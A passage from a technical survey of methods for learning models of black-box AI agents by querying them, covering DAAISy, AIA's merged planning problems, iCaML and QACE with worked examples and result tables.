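Mehta and colleagues prove that this takes only a polynomial number of planning attempts if a reasonably small set of goals covers all the states where the model is undecided and the learner can efficiently correct an over-general model from counterexamples. Models whose rules each have at most *k* variables meet these conditions, but the number of possible rules rises steeply with *k*. For three actions and ten true-or-false variables, the paper's formula gives 11,205 rules when *k* is two and about 49 million when *k* is five. A successful *pick-item* involves five variables. AIA does not need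 this limit because it starts from states in which an action works.

PLEX also has a harder starting point. Its learner cannot reset the simulator to a chosen state, so it learns only about the part of the world that it can travel around freely. Its aim is more modest, since it stops once its model is good enough for reaching a given class of goals. Mehta and colleagues give the example of a driver who can reach every place of interest in a city with a map that leaves out many of the roads. An assessor needs a more complete model, because a user may need to know about abilities that no one has asked the agent to use.

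### Reassessing an agent after an update

A software update or a broken sensor can make a learned model out of date. Restarting AIA from the empty model wastes queries if most of the agent's behavior is unchanged. *Differential Assessment of Black-Box AI Agents* (Nayyar, Verma and Srivastava, 2022) presents DAAISy, which starts from the old model and queries the agent only about the tuples that may have changed. In the paper's example, a rover could collect a rock sample with its battery half charged, but needs a full battery after an update. Mission planners who relied on the old model would send it out with too little charge.

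DAAISy also needs a short record of the updated agent's behavior. It compares the record with the old model, one predicate and action at a time. For example, if a predicate was true before an action and false afterwards, only two of the seven possible combinations of precondition and effect fit. If the old combination is not among them, DAAISy marks it as suspect. The record sometimes settles a tuple without a query. For instance, if an action worked both when a predicate was true and when it was false, the predicate is not in the precondition.

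This comparison can reveal new abilities but not lost ones, because an agent that has lost an ability does not use it, so nothing in the record contradicts the old model. To find lost abilities, Nayyar and colleagues assume that the assessor can make the agent plan optimally, so that it always takes the fewest possible steps. DAAISy uses the old model to plan between the same pairs of states. If the old model's plan is shorter than the agent's, the agent must have lost an ability. DAAISy finds the first action at which the two plans differ and marks all of that action's tuples as suspect. DAAISy therefore requires more of the agent than AIA, which needs it only to follow instructions.

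DAAISy resets the suspect tuples to "unknown" and uses queries to determine their values. If the record contains the action in question, it does this without a planner by taking a state in which the action worked, removing the predicate, and running the action again. Otherwise, it compares models in pairs, as AIA does.

Nayyar and colleagues tested the method on six standard planning problems. They created outdated models by changing tuples at random, and gave DAAISy a single record of ten steps. The table shows the average number of queries when half of the tuples had changed. The AIA column gives the number AIA needed to match DAAISy's accuracy.

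| Planning problem | DAAISy | AIA | AIA queries per DAAISy query | Pal tuples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gripper | 6.5 | 15 | 2.3 | 20 |
| Miconic | 7.7 | 32 | 4.2 | 36 |
| Satellite | 9 | 34 | 3.8 | 50 |
| Blocksworld | 11.4 | 40 | 3.5 | 52 |
| Termes | 27 | 115 | 4.3 | 134 |
| Rovers | 61 | 316 | 5.2 | 402 |

The group's workshop slides, *Differential Assessment of Black-Box AI Systems* (2022), include a comparison more favorable to DAAISy, with 21 and 23 queries against 134 for learning from scratch. The slides do not name the planning problem, but 134 is the number of queries AIA needed to learn a completely correct model for Termes in the original AIA experiments. The slides give DAAISy's accuracies as 0.9 and 0.78, so the paper's comparison for Termes, 27 queries against 115 at equal accuracy, is fairer.

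DAAISy finds the correct setting for every changed tuple that it flags, so its errors come from changed tuples that it doesn't flag. Those tuples keep their old settings in the model, and the user gets no warning. When more than half of the tuples had changed, accuracy was at least 70 percent in five of the six problems. When all of them had changed, so that every entry in the old model was wrong, accuracy was at least 50 percent in all six. These are large improvements from ten observed steps, but a user who needs to know about every lost ability would still have to run a full assessment.

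Nayyar and colleagues leave open how much an agent has to change before starting from scratch is better. DAAISy also covers only deterministic agents. *Epistemic Exploration for Generalizable Planning and Learning in Non-Stationary Settings* (Karia, Verma and colleagues, 2024) applies a similar idea to worlds where outcomes depend on chance and the probabilities keep changing. Its system explores to fill gaps in its current model, and it needed significantly less experience than the planning and reinforcement learning methods in the comparison. But it learns in order to carry out its own tasks, not to assess another agent.

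## Classical planning: finding an instruction sequence that separates two models

When each of an agent's actions has one fixed outcome, AIA gets its queries from a classical planner, which searches for a sequence of actions that leads from a starting state to a goal. Verma and colleagues merge the two models being compared into one planning problem whose goal is a state where the models' predictions differ. The planner's solution is a list of instructions for the agent.

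### Plan outcome queries

In AIA, a starting state and a fixed list of instructions form what Verma and colleagues call a plan outcome query. In their example, a truck and a package are at the same place, and the assessor asks what would happen if the agent loaded the package, drove to a second place and unloaded it there.

Asking an agent directly for its preconditions would take far fewer queries. In their paper on causal models, Verma and Srivastava calculate that two per action would be enough, one from a state where the action fails and one from a state where it works. An agent with nine actions would then need 18 queries, whereas AIA used 370 for one such agent. But direct queries can take the agent more work to answer. If it does not know its preconditions and can only find out what an action does by executing it, it has to try the action in every possible state, while a plan outcome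 query requires it to execute at most as many actions as the plan contains.

In *Learning Causally Accurate Models for Autonomous Assessment of Deterministic Black-Box Agents*, a 2024 technical report on AIA, Verma and Srivastava also prove that an agent with its possible transitions in a table can answer a query in time at most polynomial in the sizes of the table and the query.

*Model Elicitation through Direct Questioning* (2020) defines its own kind of distinguishing query for a robot that is learning a person's model. The robot gives the person a planning task, and the person answers with a plan. To test whether the person's model contains a certain condition, the robot adjusts the starting state so that the task is harder with the condition than without it. In AIA, by contrast, the assessor supplies the plan and the agent only has to follow it.

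### Merging two models into one problem

Suppose AIA is comparing two models of *load_truck*, an action that puts a package *p* into a truck *t* at a location *l*. Model 1 requires both the truck and the package to be at the location. Model 2 requires only the truck to be there. Both predict that the package ends up in the truck. The merged planning problem takes five steps to build:

1. Make two copies of every predicate, one for each model. For example, *at*₁ records where things are according to model 1, and *at*₂ records where they are according to model 2. Both copies begin with the values from the starting state.
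2. Add a flag that is false at the start.
3. Allow an action whenever at least one of the models allows it.
4. If both models allow the action, apply each model's effects to its own copy of the predicates. If only one model allows it, make the flag true.
5. Set the goal: either the flag is true, or some predicate is true in one copy and false in the other.

For the two models of *load_truck*, the merged action is:

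```
load_truck(p, t, l)

precondition:
    (at₁(t, l) and at₁(p, l))  or  at₂(t, l)

effects:
    when  at₁(t, l) and at₁(p, l) and at₂(t, l):
        in₁(p, t) and in₂(p, t)
    when exactly one of these holds:
            at₁(t, l) and at₁(p, l)
            at₂(t, l)
        flag
```

The merged problem has the same actions as the original models and slightly more than twice as many predicates. Its size does not depend on the number of other candidate models. PDDL allows effects that apply only under a condition, so AIA can pass the problem to an existing planner that supports them.

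### Solving it by hand

If the truck and the package both start at the depot and loading there is the only possible action, no plan reaches the goal. Both models allow the loading, and the two copies of "the package is in the truck" become true together. Loading the package again changes nothing, because neither model yet includes the fact that a loaded package is no longer at the depot.

Now suppose the truck can also drive to the harbor, and the two models agree about driving. After the drive, both copies have the truck at the harbor and the package at the depot. The planner then tries to load the package at the harbor. Model 2 allows this because the truck is there, but model 1 doesn't, because the package is still at the depot. The flag becomes true, so the planner has a two-step solution.

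The query is therefore to put the truck and the package at the depot and tell the agent to drive to the harbor and load the package there. Model 1 predicts that the agent will complete one step, and model 2 predicts two. If the truck had started at the harbor, the loading step alone would have been enough. AIA goes through its pool of starting states and uses the first one from which the planner finds a plan.

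When the models differ in an effect, the planner reaches the goal by making the two copies differ instead of by setting the flag. Suppose a third model has the same precondition as model 2 but predicts that loading changes nothing. Both models allow loading regardless of where the truck is. After loading, the package is in the truck in model 2's copy but not in the third model's copy.

A real delivery agent given the two-step query would drive to the harbor and then fail to load the package. AIA does not treat this failed step as grounds for rejecting model 2. Verma and Srivastava give an example in which rejecting a model after a failed step would be a mistake. A package is in a truck, but the truck is not where the agent has to unload it, so the unloading fails. One unfinished model correctly requires the package to be in the truck but does not yet cover the truck's location, so it predicts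 success. A false model requires the package to be outside the truck, so it predicts failure. Rejecting the model that predicted the wrong result would eliminate the correct one. AIA instead works out the failed action's preconditions first, as described earlier.

### A plan exists exactly when a distinguishing query exists

Verma and colleagues prove that, for a given starting state, the merged problem has a solution if and only if some plan outcome query from that state separates the two models.

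If the planner finds a plan, the plan and its starting state form a distinguishing query, because the two models predict different responses to it. Before the last step, both models allow every action, and each copy of the predicates changes as its own model predicts. If the last step sets the flag, only one model predicts that the agent completes that step. If the last step makes the copies disagree, both models predict that the agent completes the plan, but they predict different final states.

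Conversely, if some query separates the models, there is a first instruction at which their predictions differ. Before it, the copies are identical. At that instruction, either only one model allows the action, which sets the flag, or both allow it and predict different results, which makes the copies differ. The instructions through that one therefore solve the merged problem.

The theorem is most useful when there is no plan. If a planner searches exhaustively and finds no plan, then no list of instructions of any length can separate the two models from that state. An assessor who samples queries at random can never establish this, because a query they haven't tried might still separate the models.

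### Keeping unfinished models from agreeing by accident

Most of the models AIA compares are incomplete, and a missing entry can make a false model fit the agent's behavior. In an example from Verma and Srivastava, AIA starts from an empty model and tests how *unload* depends on whether the package is in the truck. The correct model requires the package to be in the truck, and a rival requires it to be outside.

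Suppose the package starts on the ground beside the truck, and the query is to load it and then unload it. Neither model includes the effects of loading yet, so both predict that the package will still be on the ground after the first step. The correct model therefore predicts that unloading will fail, while the rival predicts success. The agent completes both steps, so AIA would reject the correct model.

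AIA prevents this by adding a dummy predicate, which means that the models do not determine whether the package is in the truck. It is false at the start, and three rules govern it:

- An action makes the dummy true if the models have no entry for the action's effect on "in the truck".
- An action can run only when the dummy is true if the models have no entry for "in the truck" in its precondition.
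- The action under test can run if its own condition holds or if the dummy is true.

In the example, neither model has an entry for "in the truck" in the precondition of *load*, so neither allows the first step. Their predictions are now the same, so the planner has to look for another query. The new query can start with the package already in the truck and tell the agent to unload it. The agent succeeds if the truck is in the right place, and AIA correctly rejects the rival. AIA uses the dummy only for planning and leaves it out of the learned model. *Learning Interpretable Action Models of Simulated Agents Through Agent Interrogation* (Marpally, 2021) shows the same error and remedy with a robot that puts down a block and picks it up again.

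The dummy also restricts the order in which AIA can work. With an empty model, the planner cannot find a query about an effect, because every action requires the dummy to be true and nothing can make it true. Marpally therefore has AIA process preconditions before effects. The theorem therefore applies to the models with the dummy included. If the dummy were left out, running an action once would separate two otherwise empty models that differ in one of its effects, whereas the planner, which includes the dummy, correctly reports that no safe query exists yet.

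### Results on ten planning problems

Verma and colleagues tested AIA on simulated agents, each of which ran a model from the International Planning Competition, a contest that provides standard test problems for planners. AIA could not see these models. They ran AIA ten times for each type of problem and used the Fast Downward planner to find the queries. AIA learned the correct model in every case.

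The table gives the average number of queries. The third column is the number of pal tuples (the undecided entries of a model), calculated with the AIA paper's formula as twice the number of predicates times the number of actions. The fifth column gives the smaller counts that Nayyar and colleagues reported for six of the problems in their work on reassessing agents.

| Planning problem | Queries | Pal tuples by the formula | Queries as a share of these | Pal tuples counted by Nayyar and colleagues | Time per query |
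|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gripper | 17 | 30 | 57% | 20 | 18.0 ms |
| Blocksworld | 48 | 72 | 67% | 52 | 8.4 ms |
| Miconic | 39 | 80 | 49% | 36 | 9.2 ms |
| Parking | 63 | 144 | 44% | – | 16.5 ms |
| Logistics | 68 | 216 | 31% | – | 24.4 ms |
| Satellite | 41 | 170 | 24% | 50 | 11.6 ms |
| Termes | 134 | 308 | 44% | 134 | 17.0 ms |
| Rovers | 370 | 1,476 | 25% | 402 | 5.1 ms |
| Barman | 357 | 2,822 | 13% | – | 18.5 ms |
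| Freecell | 535 | 2,000 | 27% | – | 2.24 s |

AIA uses 17 queries for 30 tuples in Gripper and 357 for 2,822 in Barman, a larger problem. Much of this drop in queries per tuple comes from the formula, which pairs every predicate with every action even when the two cannot go together. In Gripper, a robot carries balls between rooms. Its *move* action involves two rooms and no balls, so a predicate about where a ball is cannot appear in it. Leaving out such pairs reduces Gripper's 30 tuples to 20.

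By the smaller counts, AIA used between 0.8 and 1.1 queries per tuple in all six problems, including the large Rovers problem. This is well below the three comparisons per tuple that AIA might need, and the total is tiny compared with the number of possible models. But it suggests that AIA needs about one query for each tuple it has to fill in, whatever the size of the problem.

Planning was fast in nine of the ten problems. At the average rates in the table, the queries for Rovers took about two seconds in total, and those for Barman about seven. The exception, Freecell, took about 20 minutes. Another planner, FF, gave similar results.

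These experiments are a good test of the query generation and the rules for rejecting models, but a much weaker test of how AIA would perform with an unfamiliar agent, because every agent's true model used the assessor's predicates and had the form AIA was built to learn.

### Agents that report images

The researchers also tried AIA on two simulated games that return a picture of the final state: Sokoban, in which the player pushes blocks onto goal squares, and Doors, in which the player collects keys to get through locked rooms. According to Marpally, the program turned each picture into predicates by finding the grid squares, comparing the contents of each with the game's images by color or shape, and listing the predicates that were true.

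AIA learned the correct model of both games. Sokoban took 201 queries on average, and the formula gives 210 tuples for it. Doors, the exception mentioned earlier, took 252 queries for only 40 tuples.

The tests show that the agent does not have to know the user's predicates, since AIA needs only a way to compute them from what the simulator returns. They do not show that AIA can cope with image recognition errors, because the grids were simple enough for Marpally to assume that the program read every picture correctly. Marpally also included in AIA's starting model some predicates that the simulator uses to draw and process the image, so AIA did not have to learn everything.

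### What the comparison with FAMA shows

FAMA, the passive learner in the AIA experiments, also uses a planner, but it treats learning itself as a planning problem whose solution is a model that explains the records it has received. Verma and colleagues gave it more and more random records until it ran out of memory. AIA converged more steadily than FAMA and took less time per query.

FAMA had serious trouble with four of the ten problems. It generated an incorrect planning problem for Logistics and ran out of memory on Freecell and Barman. It could not learn the correct model for Termes because it assumes that no action requires a predicate to be false, and some Termes actions do. These results reflect limits of FAMA's learning method and software, so they are weak evidence about the value of choosing queries well.

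Even on the other six problems, AIA and FAMA differed both in how they obtained their data and in how they learned from it. Verma and colleagues gave FAMA random records because AIA is meant to generate useful ones automatically. The comparison therefore shows that AIA as a whole did better than FAMA with random data. To measure how much the planner's choice of queries contributed, one could run AIA's elimination procedure on random queries, or give FAMA the records that AIA's queries produced. The AIA paper reports neither experiment.

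The earlier blue-crate example is a stronger argument for queries because it does not depend on this experiment. Verma and Srivastava add in the 2024 report that records of trips within one city do not show whether a truck can drive to another city.

### iCaML: discovering capabilities first

AIA needs a list of the agent's actions. For some agents, such as the *Zelda*-playing program introduced earlier, the only list available is one of keystrokes. In 2022, Verma and colleagues published a method that finds higher-level capabilities, such as defeating Ganon, and then describes them. They released the code as *Interactive Capability Model Learning (iCaML)*.

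They tested the value of these descriptions in an online study of the game. 41 people read descriptions of the keystrokes, and 43 read descriptions of six capabilities the method had learned. Each person answered five questions about how the program could get from one pictured state to another. The people who read the capability descriptions answered more questions correctly and were significantly faster on all five.

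iCaML begins by giving the agent random tasks and recording the states it passes through. It translates each state into the user's predicates and deletes consecutive repeats. Any remaining change from one state to the next becomes a candidate capability. For example, if Ganon is alive and next to the player in one state and gone in the next, the candidate is a first version of "defeat Ganon". iCaML then replaces the particular characters and squares with variables and merges candidates that have the same form.

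These first descriptions are incomplete. For instance, a capability that opens a door would not show that effect in a record where the door was already open. To fill in the missing entries, iCaML uses the same procedure as AIA, with a planner that finds a sequence of capabilities on which two versions of a description disagree.

The agent cannot follow that sequence because it does not recognize "defeat Ganon" as an instruction. iCaML cannot translate the capability into a fixed list of keystrokes either, since the right keystrokes depend on the player's position. Instead, it uses the partial descriptions to work out which states the sequence should pass through, and turns each into a full simulator state. It then asks the agent to get from each state to the next by any means available. Verma and colleagues call this a state reachability query, and the response is yes or no.

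Suppose iCaML has not yet determined whether Ganon must be alive for "defeat Ganon" to work. It gives the agent the task of going from a state with a living Ganon beside the player to the same state without Ganon. The agent succeeds, so iCaML rejects the model in which Ganon must already be dead.

State reachability queries require more of the agent than plan outcome queries do, because the agent must be able to accept a goal state and work out for itself how to reach it. The assessor also learns about the results of the agent's planning, which a list of keystrokes written by the assessor would not reveal.

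### What iCaML guarantees

Verma and colleagues prove that the learned descriptions account for every change in the recorded behavior. They also prove that, whenever a capability's preconditions hold, some sequence of the agent's basic actions produces the capability's effects, but they do not show that the agent's own policy would choose that sequence. iCaML is certain to discover every capability only as the number of random records approaches infinity, so any practical assessment could miss a rarely used one.

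Both proofs assume that the agent is deterministic and that the user's predicates can express its capabilities. They also assume local connectivity, which means that the agent can move between any two simulator states that look the same in the user's vocabulary. In the *Zelda* game, the predicates leave out which way the player is facing, although the player has to face Ganon to strike. The condition can still hold because a player facing the wrong way can turn around. It would fail if the vocabulary left out something the agent could not change, such as whether its sword was broken.

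Predicates that depend on one another cause a further problem. AIA can test whether a predicate is a precondition by removing it from a state in which an action works. But the resulting state may be impossible in a game, since the player must be somewhere and a square cannot be both clear and occupied. Marpally notes that a query may then fail for that reason, even though the predicate is not a precondition. Checking all the valid states would avoid this error but takes too much computation, so the learned model may contain some false preconditions.

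### How the number of queries grows with the grid

Verma and colleagues tested iCaML on four games with grids of different sizes. Besides *Zelda*, these were *Cook-Me-Pasta*, in which the player combines ingredients; *Escape*, in which the player pushes blocks into holes to clear a path; and *Snowman*, in which the player stacks three pieces in order. Their graphs show the number of queries rising with grid size in every game.

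Marpally gives exact figures for an earlier version of the method. That version did not use variables, so it counted the same one-square move at two places on the grid as two capabilities.

| Game | Squares in the grid | Capabilities found | Pal tuples | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zelda | 12 | 6 | 288 | 235 |
| Zelda | 64 | 16 | 2,688 | 2,423 |
| Cook-Me-Pasta | 20 | 30 | 3,000 | 2,136 |
| Cook-Me-Pasta | 64 | 58 | 14,732 | 11,115 |
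| Escape | 9 | 4 | 136 | 114 |
| Escape | 42 | 31 | 4,464 | 3,602 |
| Snowman | 20 | 57 | 5,358 | 3,953 |
| Snowman | 42 | 74 | 11,840 | 9,228 |
| Snowman | 64 | 51 | 9,996 | 8,401 |

On every grid Marpally tested, the method used 0.7 to 0.9 queries per tuple, close to AIA's rate on the competition problems. The totals are much higher because each square adds its own predicates and a larger grid often yields more capabilities. The method needed fewer queries for Snowman on 64 squares than on 42 because the random game on the larger grid happened to reveal fewer capabilities.

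These games have no official model to compare with the learned one, so Marpally checked whether the learned model could be used to find a route from the start of each recorded game to every later state in it. It always could. But the method had discovered the capabilities from these same records, so the check provides little evidence about situations the records do not cover.

### Agents that search and agents that follow a policy

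The 2022 experiments compared two ways of answering a state reachability query. Search agents used A*, a standard search algorithm, to look for a route to the requested state. Policy agents followed a fixed rule for choosing an action in each state.

Policy agents needed more queries than search agents in almost every case. Verma and colleagues explain that many queries failed because the agent's policy would not pass through the requested states. For example, a policy that always collects the key first might never reach a state in which Ganon is dead and the key is still on the floor. The agent would fail that query even though it defeats Ganon in every game. Each query took less time, however, because a policy agent only has to follow its policy, while a search agent explores the states exhaustively.

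A "no" from an agent that searches exhaustively therefore means that no sequence of keystrokes leads to the requested state, while a "no" from a policy agent means only that its policy does not reach that state. The policies in these experiments were written by hand, so the results do not show how many queries would fail with a learned policy.

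## Non-deterministic planning: finding a policy that separates two models

AIA's fixed lists of instructions work badly when an action can have several outcomes, so QACE sends the agent a query policy instead. The policy comes from a planner for fully observable non-deterministic (FOND) problems, in which the planner knows the possible outcomes of each action but not their probabilities.

### Why a fixed list of instructions fails

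The QACE paper includes a small driving problem that shows the difficulty. A vehicle has to get from A to C on one-way roads. (The letters replace the paper's location codes.)

| Location | Roads lead to | Spare tire |
|---|---|---|
| A (start) | B, D | No |
| B | C, E | No |
| C (destination) | – | No |
| D | B, F | Yes |
| E | C | Yes |
| F | E | Yes |

Each drive gets the vehicle to the next location but has an 80 percent chance of leaving it with a flat tire. A vehicle with a flat cannot drive on. Changing the flat tire requires a spare at the current location and uses up that spare.

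The direct route from A to B to C works 20 percent of the time, because a flat at B strands the vehicle. The longer route through D, F and E has a spare at every stop, but a fixed list has to specify in advance whether to change the tire at each one. Suppose the agent stops at the first instruction it cannot carry out, as in AIA's queries. A list with no tire changes works only if the tire survives all three drives, which happens 0.8 percent of the time. The best list has a change at every stop and works only if the tire goes flat on every drive, which happens 51 percent of the time.

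One policy that solves the problem is to change the tire if it is flat and otherwise drive to the next stop on the long route. The vehicle always reaches C in at most seven steps.

### Weak, strong and strong cyclic solutions

Planning researchers distinguish three types of solution by what they guarantee.

| Type | Guarantee | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Reaches the goal if the outcomes are favorable | Drive from A to B to C and hope for no flat at B |
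| Strong | Always reaches the goal within a fixed number of steps | Drive through D, F and E, changing the tire whenever it is flat |
| Strong cyclic | Always reaches the goal eventually, but may have to repeat steps | Take the same route when a tire change can fail and the driver has to try again |

The last example differs slightly from the original problem, in which tire changes always work. *Weak, strong, and strong cyclic planning via symbolic model checking* (Cimatti, Pistore and colleagues, 2003) describes strong cyclic solutions as "iterative trial-and-error strategies".

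The guarantee of a strong cyclic solution depends on an assumption called fairness. *Algorithms for Deciding the Safety of States in Fully Observable Non-deterministic Problems* (2026) defines fairness to mean that if an agent takes an action infinitely many times in the same state, each possible outcome occurs infinitely many times. A wheel nut that has rusted solid would violate fairness, because no number of attempts would loosen it.

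*Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (2026) points out that fairness sets no limit on the number of attempts. An assessor, however, has to stop at some point. Suppose a tire change works one time in ten, and the assessor allows four attempts in each of five runs. There is a 12 percent chance that all 20 attempts fail. The assessor then learns nothing from the query, even though the policy would have succeeded eventually.

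### What QACE sends to the agent

Verma and colleagues call QACE's query a policy simulation query. It has five parts:

- a starting state
- a query policy that covers every state the agent can reach by following it
- a stopping condition
- a limit on the number of steps in each run
- a number of runs

The experiments used five runs and a step limit of twice the depth of the deepest policy in QACE's queries. If the deepest policy were the seven-step one for the driving problem, each run could last up to 14 steps. The response counts as a success if at least one run meets the stopping condition, so one unlucky run does not make it a failure.

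Leaving the outcome probabilities until last keeps the number of candidate models finite. A pal tuple has only three settings, but a probability can be any number between zero and one, so including probabilities in the models would make the number of candidates infinite.

### Merging models that have several outcomes

QACE could search directly for a separating policy by tracking pairs of states, one for each candidate model. Verma and colleagues found that this scales poorly with the number of capabilities and objects, so they turn the search into a FOND planning problem.

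The merged problem has the same two copies of every predicate, the same flag and the same goal as in AIA. The difference is that the planner now has to allow for several outcomes. For each one, the merged capability has three conditional effects:

1. If both models allow the capability, each copy changes as its own model predicts for that outcome.
2. If only the first model allows it, the flag becomes true.
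3. If only the second model allows it, the flag becomes true.

Both copies always receive the same outcome, so that chance differences don't count as disagreements between the models. Suppose two models describe driving identically. If each copy had its own random outcome, one drive could produce a flat tire in the first copy and a good tire in the second, and the planner would wrongly report that driving separates the models.

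The pairing exists only in the planning problem, because the real agent produces a single outcome at each step. This causes no confusion before the last step, because the two models differ in one capability and agree about everything until the agent uses it, and the assessor can see the state the agent has reached.

### Finding out where a robot must be to move

The *move-vehicle* capability introduced earlier shows how the merged problem works. Suppose QACE has already learned that the robot needs charge to move and is now testing whether it must be at the starting location named in the instruction. Model 1 requires the robot to be there, and model 2 requires it to be somewhere else. The merged capability is:

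```
move-vehicle(from, to)

precondition:
    (charge₁ and at₁(from))  or  (charge₂ and not at₂(from))

effects, for each possible outcome:
    when both models' preconditions hold:
        apply the outcome to copy 1 and to copy 2
    when only model 1's precondition holds:
        flag
    when only model 2's precondition holds:
        flag
```

Suppose a charged robot at the counter is told to move to the red table. Model 1 allows this and model 2 does not, so the flag becomes true whichever outcome occurs, and the planner needs only this one instruction. The real robot moves, so QACE rejects model 2.

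QACE then compares model 1 with model 3, in which the robot's location makes no difference. Both models allow the previous instruction, so the planner needs a different one. It can leave the robot at the counter and tell it to move from the red table to the dishwasher, which only model 3 allows. The robot stays where it is in all five runs, so QACE rejects model 3 and keeps the location requirement.

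### How PRP finds a policy

The merged problem can go to any FOND planner. QACE uses PRP, which Muise, McIlraith and Beck introduced in *Improved Non-deterministic Planning by Exploiting State Relevance*. PRP builds a policy by solving a series of classical planning problems:

1. Replace each action with several deterministic ones, one for each outcome, as if the planner could choose what happens. Driving becomes "drive without a flat" and "drive and get a flat".
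2. Find an ordinary plan to the goal. In the driving problem, the vehicle could drive from A to B to C without a flat.
3. Check the other outcomes of every step. When one leads to a state that the policy does not cover, find a plan from there and add it.
4. If there is no plan from that state, treat it as a dead end. Forbid any action that might lead to it, and start again.

A flat tire at B is a dead end, because B has no spare. PRP therefore rules out driving to B, starts again, and finds the route through D, F and E. When it checks what happens after a flat at each stop, it adds the tire changes.

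PRP also removes irrelevant facts from its rules. For example, a rule for changing a flat tire at E can leave out whether D still has a spare. One rule can then cover many states, which in some problems makes the policy exponentially smaller.

Muise and colleagues compared PRP with FIP, the best earlier planner of this kind, on 415 problems. PRP either found a strong cyclic policy or proved that none existed for 378 of them, and FIP did so for 289. PRP usually spent more than 99 percent of its time finding classical plans. Producing a QACE query is therefore mostly classical planning, repeated for different outcomes.

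Faster planners are now available. *PRP Rebooted* (Muise, McIlraith and Beck, 2024) presents a successor to PRP that outperformed four leading FOND planners in 17 of 18 types of problem. *FONDANT* (2026) introduces a planner for strong policies and for "best-effort" policies, which are useful when no policy can guarantee success.

### Does a separating policy always exist?

Verma and colleagues state in a lemma that the merged problem has a strong solution whenever the two models differ in a single predicate at a single location. Cimatti, Roveri and Traverso, in *Strong Planning in Non-Deterministic Domains via Model Checking*, define a strong solution as a plan that reaches the goal regardless of non-determinism. If the lemma were true, an assessor could always separate such models within a fixed number of steps.

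According to the proof sketch, a separating policy must end with the disputed capability, because the models agree about all the others. Running this capability then produces a disagreement. This result is weaker than the claim it is meant to prove, because it assumes that the planner has already found a policy and does not show that the agent can reach a state where the models disagree.

The driving problem is a counterexample. Suppose two models differ only in whether a tire change uses up the spare. To separate them, the agent has to change a tire, so it needs a flat at a location with a spare.

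If the vehicle starts at A with a good tire, the best policy visits D, F and E and changes the tire at the first flat. But the tire has a 0.8 percent chance of surviving all three drives, which leaves the vehicle at E with a good tire. The only road from there leads to C, which has no spare and no road out. The agent can then never change a tire, so the merged problem has neither a strong solution nor a strong cyclic one.

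Starting the vehicle at D with a flat tire instead solves this problem, because a single instruction then separates the models. The lemma is therefore correct only if the starting state is suitable and some possible state separates the two models. As the AIA work showed, some pairs of models make the same predictions in every state that can occur.

Effects that occur only sometimes cause another difficulty. Suppose that in one candidate model of the cafe robot, a pick-up sometimes drains the battery, and in another it never does. A successful pick-up looks the same under both models, so the robot may have to put the can down and pick it up again many times, until the battery runs out, to separate them. This is at best a strong cyclic solution, so the number of steps has no fixed limit.

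Muise and colleagues note that PRP may return a strong cyclic policy even when a strong one exists. QACE therefore needs its step limit in practice, despite the lemma's guarantee.

### What a dead end does to a query

Dead ends are usually a minor problem in a simulator. If no strong cyclic policy exists, PRP returns the best policy it has found, and that may be good enough. In the counterexample, a single run fails to reach a tire change 0.8 percent of the time, and the chance that all five runs fail is about 3 in 100 billion. A policy that reached the disputed capability in only 20 percent of runs would still have a 67 percent chance of reaching it at least once in five runs. The assessor can also choose another starting state.

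The assessor must not treat a dead end as evidence about the disputed capability. For example, if a vehicle never changes a tire, the assessor cannot learn whether a change uses up the spare. The response includes every step of every run, so the assessor can check whether the agent ever used the capability.

Verma and colleagues suggest that QACE could work without a simulator when safety is not a concern. Dead ends would then matter more, because a person might have to recharge the robot or rescue the vehicle before the assessment could continue.

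### Finding the possible outcomes

QACE repeats runs because an action can have more than one outcome, and a single run shows only one of them. To find out whether picking up a can may drain the battery, it has a charged robot pick up a can in each of five runs. If the robot loses its charge in any of them, QACE adds this as a possible outcome.

If the robot keeps its charge every time, the evidence is weaker. An outcome with a probability of 20 percent has a 33 percent chance of never appearing in five runs, and one with a probability of 5 percent has a 77 percent chance.

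QACE has more chances to find a missing outcome because it tests each capability twice for every predicate, once in the precondition and once in the effect. It also adds new outcomes that appear while it is testing something else. Verma and colleagues calculate that it collects at least 2 × (number of predicates) × (number of runs) samples for each capability. For *pick-item*, with five predicates and five runs, that is at least 50 samples.

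With 50 samples, an assessor would have an 8 percent chance of missing an outcome that occurs 5 percent of the time, and a 61 percent chance of missing one that occurs 1 percent of the time. The true chances are higher, because some of the samples come from tests in which a precondition is deliberately false. A user who worries about rare accidents would need many more runs.

This qualifies the first of QACE's two theorems, which states that the learned non-deterministic model is sound and complete if the user's predicates match those that describe the agent. The proof explains how QACE learns an effect that appears in at least one run, but not how many runs are enough for every effect to appear. Verma and colleagues write elsewhere that QACE needs "a finite number of representative environment interactions", but running a query five times does not guarantee that the runs will be representative.

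The theorem also covers a user whose vocabulary lacks some of the necessary predicates. In that case, it guarantees that the model is sound but not that it is complete. "Sound" here must mean that every precondition and effect in the model is real, because the model can be unsound by the definition based on transitions. For example, without a predicate for charge, the model of *pick-item* would have to omit the charge requirement, which makes it unsound by that definition.

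### Estimating the probabilities

Once QACE has a list of possible outcomes, it estimates the probability of each by counting how often it occurs. If the robot executes *pick-item* 50 times and is holding the item after 36 of them, the estimated probability of success is 72 percent. This is the maximum likelihood estimate, the value that makes the observed results most probable.

The true figure in the earlier description was 70 percent. An estimate from 50 runs is typically off by about 6.5 percentage points, and one from 500 runs by about two. By QACE's second theorem, the estimates converge to the true values as the number of runs approaches infinity, provided that the first stage produced a sound and complete model and the effects are identifiable.

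A capability's effects are identifiable if, from at least one state, the assessor can always tell which of them occurred. Suppose the cafe robot sometimes spills a drink when putting it down, and the user's vocabulary includes "the table is wet". The assessor can recognize a spill if the table was dry, but not if it was already wet, because both outcomes then leave a drink on a wet table.

The proof sketch for the second theorem uses only samples from states where the outcomes look different, but the counting rule in the main text divides by the agent's total uses of the capability. If half the runs began with a wet table and the assessor counted every ambiguous result as "no spill", a true spill rate of ten percent would be estimated at about five percent. An assessor should therefore leave the ambiguous runs out of the count.

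Identifiable effects are sufficient but not always necessary for learning the probabilities. Suppose a robot that bumps into a door may open it, close it or leave it as it was. Closing a door that is already closed looks the same as leaving it alone, and so does opening one that is already open. No single starting state distinguishes all three outcomes, so they are not identifiable by the definition. But if the probabilities are the same whether the door starts open or closed, the assessor can measure how often a closed door opens and how often an open door closes, then subtract both from one to get the probability that the robot leaves the door as it was.

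### Five agents and one training problem each

Verma and colleagues tested QACE on five simulated agents. The counts below come from the paper's appendix.

| Agent | What it does | Predicates | Capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cafe Server Robot | Carries items around a cafe | 5 | 4 |
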